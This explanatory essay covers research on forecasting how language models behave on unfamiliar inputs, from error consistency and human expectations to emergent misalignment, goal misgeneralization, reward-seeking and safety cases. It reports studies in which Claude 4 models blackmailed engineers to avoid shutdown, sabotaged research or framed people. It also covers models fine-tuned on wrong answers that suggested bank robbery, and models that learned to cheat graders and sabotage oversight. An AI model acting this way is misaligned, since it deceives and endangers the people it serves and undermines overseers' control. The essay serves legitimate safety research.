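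Researchers who study a model's internals can also face underspecification. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on data in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words might respond to doctors or to men, and researchers can't tell which from sentences like those in the training data. The model's choices would look biased if the neuron responded to doctors, but not if it responded to men. Lee and colleagues argue that researchers should test such descriptions by checking whether they hold on new inputs. The descriptions of the attention heads that behaved differently on new strings would have failed that test.

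Li and colleagues had hundreds of small networks whose rules they had measured. The developer of a large model usually has only a few versions of it, and Li and colleagues expect individual attention heads to matter less in larger models. Huang and colleagues need only one model, but they relied on earlier research into how it might solve each task. They argue that partial knowledge of the mechanism can be enough. For the Harry Potter task, they used only one representation, of whether the model would refuse. The resulting forecasts were useful, but mostly weaker than those for tasks with a better-known mechanism.

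A competition is testing whether such forecasts work for harder reasoning. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) collected olympiad-level mathematics problems and wrote templates for most of them to vary the numbers and other details. Entrants must forecast whether a model that solves a problem will also solve its altered versions. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on its activations was right 58 per cent of the time and a classifier based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The margins of error were large, at about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively. The organisers planned to publish the entrants' results in December 2026.

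The two approaches also differ in when they can be used to make a forecast. Li and colleagues forecast a network's rule before giving it any of the new strings. Counterfactual simulation can begin only once the model has answered the new prompt, so it can provide users with a warning about an answer but can't provide developers with a forecast of the model's behavior in advance. Value probing also needs the prompt, but it can sometimes provide a warning before the model finishes answering.

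Finally, knowing that a model will be wrong isn't always enough to predict what it will do. On a yes-or-no question about a price range, anyone who knows the right answer and expects the model to get it wrong can also predict the model's answer. But an agent with access to a company's files can fail at a task in many ways, from stopping too early to deleting the wrong folder. Of Huang and colleagues' five tasks, the one about Harry Potter comes closest to forecasting behaviour, because it involves predicting whether the model will obey an instruction. Even there, the only possible outcomes were that the model would reveal the information or withhold it.

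## Whether more capable models fail more predictably

If richer world models made behaviour more predictable, more capable models should make mistakes that are more regular and easier to foresee. But capability is only a rough stand-in for richness. A larger model may score higher because it remembers more facts, follows instructions better or reasons for longer, and researchers usually compare models by size or test score without examining their world models. Among the taxi networks, for example, the small one produced more reliable routes than the large one, although their maps were about equally good. Comparisons by size are still a useful check, because if models become far more capable and their mistakes don't become more regular, any benefit from richer world models is small or offset by something else.

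### Bias and variance

Language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. An experimenter can ask the question many times and split the model's error into bias, which comes from repeating the same mistake, and variance, which comes from making different ones.

Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and a model answers ten times. Write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. Let y be the correct answer, f one of the model's answers and f̂ the average of all ten. Then

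mean of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̂‖² + mean of ‖f̂ − f‖²,

or error = bias² + variance, where ‖…‖² adds up the squared differences between two lists. A correct answer has an error of 0. A wrong one has an error of 2, because it differs from the correct list in two places.

If the model answers A four times and B, C and D twice each, six of its ten answers are wrong, so the average error is 1.2. Its average answer is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others. The squared bias is therefore 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48, and the remaining 0.72 is variance. The last column of the table shows the variance divided by the total error.

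| Ten answers (A is correct) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The two models in the middle are equally accurate, but their mistakes differ. If someone asked each of them many more times and took the most common answer, the model with scattered mistakes would be right and the one that most often answers B would be wrong.

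The share in the last column doesn't measure how hard an answer is to forecast. The model in the bottom row has the highest share, yet someone who always predicts A will be right 90 per cent of the time. A low share doesn't guarantee predictability either. A model that answers B ten times out of ten is easy to forecast after the first few answers, but an observer who has never asked the question may have no reason to expect B.

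### Errors by model size and length of reasoning

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by behaving inconsistently. They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". This is a narrower idea than world-model coherence because it involves comparing repeated attempts at one task, not different inputs that lead to the same state.

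They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier models when the research took place in summer 2025, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks were:

- **Multiple-choice questions** from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge.
- **Software problems** from SWE-bench, where an agent changes real code and a set of tests checks the result.
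- **Safety questions**, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

The models attempted each task at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt. Their main results use a version of the split based on log probabilities, but the version in the table above gave similar patterns.

Longer reasoning went with higher error-incoherence on every kind of task. Because models might simply reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent. But a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

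The results for model size were mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and on easy questions their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions.

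Part of this pattern may come from how the measure works. When a question has only one tempting wrong answer, as in the second and fourth rows of the table, variance's share of the error equals the share of correct answers. A model that improves from never getting a hard question right to sometimes getting it right therefore becomes more "incoherent" on it. Once a model improves enough to get most easy questions right every time, the errors that remain may be ones it makes every time, so its error-incoherence falls.

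Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. They ran each network from 4,096 starting points and compared where it ended up after 2,048 steps. Bias is the distance from the lowest point to the average end point, and variance is the scatter of the end points. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The taxi network similarly had a good map but sometimes lost its place. The bowl test comes closer to measuring erratic behaviour across inputs, because the networks always chose the most probable token and only the starting point varied.

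### Objections and replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. For the Gemma 3 models on MMLU, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. He also argues that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, and an extremely capable model with a few tiny, scattered errors would count as very incoherent.

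The researchers replied under the same post, accepting that the word had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the main findings. He argues that greater capability does not consistently make errors more coherent, and that scattered errors are safer than consistent ones because the model won't pursue the same wrong goal across copies and over time. The revised post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent" and the finding about length as the most robust.

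Two posts criticize that finding. The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers seem plausible than a short one can. Answers would then vary more after longer reasoning because of the questions, regardless of the model. If so, the result is weaker evidence about how models work, but observers should still expect less consistent errors after unusually long reasoning. The other post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, objects that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

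On this evidence, larger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes don't generally become more regular. This counts against a simple form of the claim that richer world models make failures regular. It doesn't test the claim directly, because the larger models may have had richer world models only in some domains, or may not have used any on these questions.

### What people expect from a model

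People often judge what a language model can do from a few of its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people generalise from those answers. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 tasks.

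For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the model's mistakes tended to affect their estimates more than its correct answers did. A version of BERT trained on the survey predicted which pairs would change people's estimates with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance.

The researchers then used BERT in place of human participants to compare eight language models. For each pair of questions, let b be a person's estimate after seeing the first answer, and let y be 1 if the model gets the second question right and 0 if it doesn't. The score for the pair is

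y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

which they average over pairs and rescale to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on the questions the model gets wrong. Each α corresponds to a person who relies on the model only above a certain level of confidence. For someone who requires 50 per cent, α is 1, and for someone who requires 99 per cent, it is 99.

| Model | Score at 50% | Score at 90% | Score at 99% |
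|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50 per cent and the worst at 99. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people rely on the models for questions the models get wrong. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the scores at 99 per cent differ little and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. Those scores mostly reflect the chance people would have given a model of correctly answering the questions it got wrong, which was just over 60 per cent for all eight models.

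GPT-4's advantage at 50 per cent doesn't show that people understood it better either. Someone who gave a model a 60 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would score 0.56 if it was right 80 per cent of the time, but 0.47 if it was right 35 per cent of the time. The individual failures are more informative. After Llama-2 correctly tracked one player's position through a series of swaps in a football team, people expected it to do the same for another player in a nearly identical problem, but it failed.

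Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024) that questions people consider easy were also easier for the models. But users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty, even with the larger models that developers had trained further to follow instructions. According to an outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, these models also tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding the question. Users may not notice such mistakes, whereas they can see when a model declines to answer.

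The researchers later collected dozens of similar failures in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problem persisted in those models, but not how common it was. Both studies cover models that are now several generations old, and people have since had time to learn from experience, so neither study shows how well people anticipate the mistakes of current models.

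### Forecasts from the demands of a task

A trained forecaster can do better than people's impressions without looking inside the model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe what each question requires and compare this with what a model can do. Their method has four steps:

1. Rate each question on 18 demands, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for a very high one. They include logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, how unusual the task is and how long it would take a person.
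2. Record which questions the language model answers correctly.
3. Train a small classifier, separate from the language model, to predict success from these ratings and from how hard the answer is to guess.
4. Rate a new question in the same way and ask the classifier for the probability of success.

For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for each scale and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

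The ratings also give each model a profile of abilities. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Unlike an average test score, this figure should stay about the same if someone adds more hard questions to the test.

The researchers trained a forecaster for each of 15 language models, based on the demands of each question, and compared it with forecasters based on the question's text. On familiar tasks, the demand-based forecasters separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternative, and their probabilities were considerably more accurate. On new tasks and new benchmarks, they were substantially better. A text-based forecaster may learn words that signal difficulty in one benchmark but not in another, whereas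 a high demand for logical reasoning means much the same in both.

"New" means that the forecaster had not trained on the task. The language model may have seen many similar questions in its training, so these results don't show that the method can forecast behaviour on inputs off-distribution for the language model. The rating for how unusual a task is might help with such inputs, but it relies on GPT-4o's judgement, not on a search of the training data. The method forecasts only whether an answer will be right, not which wrong answer the model will give.

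Still, the forecasters work without evidence about a model's internal representations, so useful forecasts of success don't require finding a world model. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses ratings on 16 of the scales to choose small sets of test questions, which reduces the work of evaluating a model.

### Uneven ability in current agents

Current models still do much better on some kinds of work than on others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines this unevenness in the coding agents that help its researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the agents succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models for users.

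| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the success rate was 11 percentage points lower on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, but it differed by 54 points between the two kinds of work. Someone who judged tasks only by how long they would take a person could therefore badly misjudge what the agents can do.

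Uneven ability can make forecasting easier for an observer who knows the success rates. Predicting success in monitoring would be right 79 per cent of the time, and predicting failure in the code for running models would be right 75 per cent. For the two-to-four-hour tasks as a whole, the best prediction is failure, and it would be right only 54 per cent of the time. But these rates go out of date quickly. Between March and October, the success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones, so forecasts based on the March figures would have been much too pessimistic by October.

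### Regular errors and expected errors

An error can be regular without anyone expecting it, like the carry-dropping machine's mistakes on four-digit sums. Expected errors can also be irregular. Most people will expect a model to fail at multiplying two 50-digit numbers without writing anything down, but it may give a different wrong answer each time.

A trained forecaster may predict errors that are neither regular nor obvious to people. For example, it may have learned that a model often fails on unusual tasks that take many steps, and so give a low chance of success to a question that looks easy. That estimate is enough for a user deciding whether to check an answer, but not for a developer who needs to know what an agent will do when it fails.

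## How narrow training spreads through what a model knows

In a model that knows a great deal, fine-tuning on one kind of code can change much more than the code it writes, because the new examples may draw on concepts that the model also uses for other tasks. The developer may not expect these wider changes. They are often systematic, but people have tended to find the rule behind them only after seeing the behaviour.

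### Facts that no training example states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from evidence in its training data that isn't in the prompt. In one experiment, they called Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the city's distance and direction from other cities, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle on the globe, and exact distances from three well-placed cities determine its location. No training example mentioned Paris or asked which city this was.

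The researchers hid five cities in this way and trained ten copies of the model, with about 5,000 examples for each city. The models named a hidden city correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. They could also combine a city's identity with other knowledge. When asked to pick a typical food of the hidden city, they gave the right option an average probability of 57 per cent, even when the other options came from neighbouring countries. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed at these questions, even with up to 200 training examples in its prompt, so the fine-tuned models must have learned the cities' identities during training.

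The training examples left out all cities within 2,000 km of City 50337, and the models did worse on these shorter distances than on longer ones, where their average error was 283 km. Treutlein and colleagues think the models had trouble producing distances unlike those in training. The models could name the city and its food, even though those questions were much less like the training task. A person who heard a model say "Paris" would probably expect it to know the distance to London, which is one of the shorter distances left out of training.

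Other tasks gave similarly uneven results. Models that had seen only a function's inputs and outputs could often write its definition in Python, but they struggled with more complicated functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. On three of these, GPT-4 was no better at the fine-tuning task itself, so a developer who compared the models only on examples like those in training would not have noticed that GPT-4 had inferred more from them. GPT-4 may have done better because it already knew more, but the two models may also have differed in their design and fine-tuning method.

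Training can affect behaviour in the same indirect way. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Claude models on texts that discussed whether Claude cheats to get a high score but did not show it cheating. The models then cheated more or less often, depending on the text. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

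In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they prepared 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. For example, when asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery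 and a Ponzi scheme.

The wrong answers caused misalignment in every field, and the correct ones didn't, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the wrong answers probably didn't just undo that training. The researchers had told a model to write the wrong answers, so the fine-tuned models might have been imitating a malicious writer. But misalignment also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each.

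Rates of misalignment vary widely between experiments. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that another group got misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time from a model with 14 billion weights. In their own experiments with mixed data, mild misalignment took only 25 per cent wrong answers in health, but 75 per cent insecure code. Learning to cheat on real programming tasks had different effects from training on insecure code. The models gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

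### Why the narrower explanation loses

Insecure code could come from at least two kinds of writer, a malicious one or a helpful assistant whose only fault is writing insecure code. Both descriptions predict the training data equally well, so the outcome of training depends on which is easier to learn given what the model already knows.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model treats an ordinary assistant as 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one, and a malicious one as 1,000 times as likely as an assistant with only the one fault. The ordinary assistant writes insecure code 5 per cent of the time and the other two 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule,

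new odds = old odds × P(example | malicious) / P(example | ordinary),

so each insecure example multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious assistant by 0.9/0.05 = 18. After three examples, the malicious assistant is nearly six times as likely as the ordinary one. It is also still 1,000 times as likely as the assistant with one fault, and no number of further examples of this kind will change that.

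Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, although fine-tuning adjusts weights and doesn't literally calculate such odds. While learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, which they call personas. Strengthening a malicious persona makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so training strengthens that persona. The persona comes with opinions and habits that were never in the fine-tuning data, and these appear when someone asks about other subjects.

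To predict how narrow training will spread, an observer would need to know both the training data and how likely the model was to imitate each kind of character beforehand. That likelihood depends on how the model's earlier training text describes people who write insecure code or give bad advice, and a richer model can imitate more kinds of characters.

### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features. The method had four steps:

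1. Measure how much each feature's average activity on the 44 questions rose after fine-tuning on wrong answers.
2. Take the 1,000 features that looked most promising.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and see whether the model becomes misaligned. Subtract it from a misaligned model's activations, and see whether the model recovers.
4. Look at the texts that activate the features with the strongest effects.

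The strongest feature, "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Before answering, some of the reasoning models also wrote about taking on a "bad boy" persona.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in previously well-behaved models, while other edits returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that pretraining text shapes the behaviour that fine-tuning data leave unspecified.

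The features also show some differences between misaligned models. In the OpenAI study, strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and their feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active. But no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature.

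A developer could use the toxic persona feature as an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training answers were wrong, while the misalignment score was still zero and rose only at higher proportions. The feature also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. However, the researchers had chosen it because it controlled misbehaviour they already knew about. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100, but an observer who had never heard of emergent misalignment would have had to recognise which of the 100 mattered.

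Some useful evidence may be available even before fine-tuning starts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment spreads broadly but unevenly across questions, and that the original model's activations on a question could predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. This is closer to a real forecast, but learning how activations relate to alignment scores requires results from models that have already been fine-tuned.

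### A single added direction

A simpler account makes no mention of characters. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, argue that fine-tuning often does little more than add one fixed direction to the activations. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights, using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. At each token, they measured what the addition contributed:

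Δh = h(with the addition) − h(without it).

Researchers took 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and compared the 40 contributions in pairs. Almost all lay along the same line, even though the passage had nothing to do with the task.

The researchers also trained a single direction from scratch, without LoRA. It worked at least as well as LoRA on tasks such as identifying a hidden city or function. For a model that had learned to choose safe options, the direction they extracted from LoRA raised the scores of words such as "cautious" and "lowering", as well as "clarinet". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) applies the same analysis to insecure code.

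This account is largely compatible with the persona account. A persona feature is also a direction, and Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning works by finding a direction for a general concept that the model already uses in many tasks. Their work explains how fine-tuning could reach such a concept, and the OpenAI study identifies some of these concepts. The two accounts would differ if the model had to work out in each new situation what sort of character it was playing. The uneven spread of misalignment is consistent with this, but a fixed direction could also produce it, because later layers combine the direction with whatever else is in the activations, so its effect can vary between questions.

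One experiment shows how large such differences can be. Researchers trained a direction to make the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. They added the same direction every time, but the model's choices still depended on the trigger, apparently because the direction changed how much attention the model paid to the trigger. Neither this model nor one trained with LoRA could reliably report that it had a trigger, so the task does not show successful out-of-context reasoning.

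The spread can be hard to forecast even when the mechanism is simple. For hidden cities and functions, the directions that training added were usually very different from the most obvious candidate, the difference between the activations for the real name and those for the code name. They also varied with the random seed. LoRA on one well-chosen layer produced out-of-context reasoning about cities and functions, but LoRA on every layer produced almost none, possibly because it overfit more easily. So to predict the spread, an observer who knew the model and all the training examples would also have needed to know which layers LoRA was applied to.

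### Knowledge and aims

Two agents with the same world model can act differently if they have different goals. This matters less for a model that only reports the state of a game board than for one that chooses what to do. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gives a simple example from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but doesn't pursue the goal its trainers intended. They also found it in three other games.

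| Game | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Runs to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Goes to the top right corner |
| Maze with shapes | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chooses the gem 89 per cent of the time |
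| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Tends to collect every key before opening the remaining chests |

An observer can try to infer a goal R from the agent's behaviour τ. In the researchers' notation,

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × η(R),

where η(R) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand and p(τ | R) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to behave this way. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to go right will behave alike, so the odds between the two goals never change. This is underspecification again, and a detailed map of the level inside the agent would not help, since both agents need the same map.

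Finding something inside the network that looks like a goal may not be enough to predict its behavior either. In the CoinRun agent, the component that chose moves had learned to go right, while the component that estimated future reward had learned to assign high value to a particular location. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the reward estimates could have mispredicted its moves.

Once an observer knows an agent's goal, a good world model makes the agent's behavior easier to forecast, because the agent is more likely to reach that goal. The same competence makes a wrong goal more dangerous, because the agent can get past obstacles that would have stopped a less capable one before it did much damage.

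More varied training can correct the goal, but it is hard to guess how much variety is needed. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) found that placing it anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to look for coins everywhere. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese within a region near the corner, but the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

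### Attempts to steer the spread

If training on wrong answers in a narrow field can make a model malicious, training on good answers might make it behave well more generally. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it further on a small number of correct answers. After 35 training steps, 0.1 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned if it had been trained on secure code, and 0.5 per cent if it had been trained on correct health advice. At the end of training, however, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good examples from another field seem to have reduced the broader misalignment more than they reduced the habit of writing insecure code.

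Anthropic faced a harder version of the problem with models it was preparing for release. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of reducing such behaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets. The table gives the model's average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

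| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last dataset is the most interesting for off-distribution behaviour, because in it the model only gives advice and never has to resist temptation itself. The dataset's quality mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent.

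Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem came from a gap in training. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools, but the tests gave the model tools to use. The model may have treated the unfamiliar prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in science fiction would. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. When the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

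These findings fit the account in which training changes how the model represents its own character. But the researchers reached them by trying many datasets rather than by predicting from the model's internals which one would work, and they describe several of the results as surprising. The advice data also did better than the similar dilemmas on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour, so its benefit was not limited to the three tests.

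The audit matters because a low rate of misbehavior on a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere if the model has trained on similar cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Someone who knew only the blackmail rate would have been too optimistic about Sonnet 4.5.

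Anthropic has not found a dependable way to make alignment training have broad effects. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This seems to conflict with emergent misalignment, where training on a few thousand examples had broad effects. One possible explanation is that an ordinary assistant almost never gives malicious advice, so examples of it strongly favour a different character. The model would have given a polite answer in a conversation anyway, so training on one changes little about how it acts elsewhere.

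### Varied training and reward-seeking

Variety helped in CoinRun, and Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training helped Claude too. But variety can favour an unwanted strategy if that strategy works everywhere. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as working out what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

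Suppose training has a fixed budget of 1,000 rewarded attempts. If they are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment is rewarded at most 100 times. If they are spread over 500, it is rewarded about twice. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards can work in every environment, so it may be rewarded up to 1,000 times in either case.

Varying the training environments removes an unwanted strategy only if that strategy loses reward in some of them. Running to the right loses reward when the coin is somewhere else. Seeking reward doesn't, because the grader determines what earns reward in every environment. Training scores therefore can't distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that has the intended goal and does equally well.

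Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart outside training. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and used made-up documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more strongly favoured what the grader rewarded. Apollo Research also reports testing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The average shift in the grader's favour was 86 per cent in a copy that had learned to cheat for reward and 33 per cent in the original.

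The effect doesn't appear in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A forecast that reinforcement learning will make a model seek reward would have been right for o3 but not for Olmo 3.

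## What world-model evidence can do in a safety case

A forecast that holds for o3 but not for Olmo 3 is of limited use to a developer deciding whether to release a third model. The developer usually has many such pieces of evidence, some much stronger than others, and needs a way to combine them. One way is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) note that six British industries use safety cases and explain how a developer could write one for an advanced AI system.

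### From claims to evidence

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its bills, and requires the agent to ask a manager before making any payment over $1,000. The main claim of the safety case might be that the agent has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a large loss in its first year. Nobody can check this directly, so the developer divides it into narrower claims, for example that outsiders can't give the agent instructions and that the agent always asks before making large payments. Each narrower claim needs an argument based on evidence, such as test results. Clymer and colleagues recommend drawing the whole structure as a diagram so that reviewers can see which claims depend on which.

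Developers can also give each claim a probability and combine them:

P(A and B) = P(B | A) × P(A).

A reviewer might be 99.9 per cent sure that the tests measured the agent's behaviour correctly, but only 90 per cent sure that, if they did, the agent will behave the same way in use. That reviewer can be only about 90 per cent sure that both claims are true. More testing of the same kind would raise the first number, which is already high, but would not change the second.

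Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it behaves well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. World models matter most for the argument from good behaviour, which assumes that the system behaved as intended in reliable tests under many conditions and that it will continue to do so in use. The second premise requires a forecast of off-distribution behaviour. It can fail because inputs in use differ systematically from those in the tests, or because some harmful inputs are too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear eventually in use. The paper suggests, among other things, studying the biases of the training process to predict how a model will generalise. The inductive bias probe does something similar for small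 networks.

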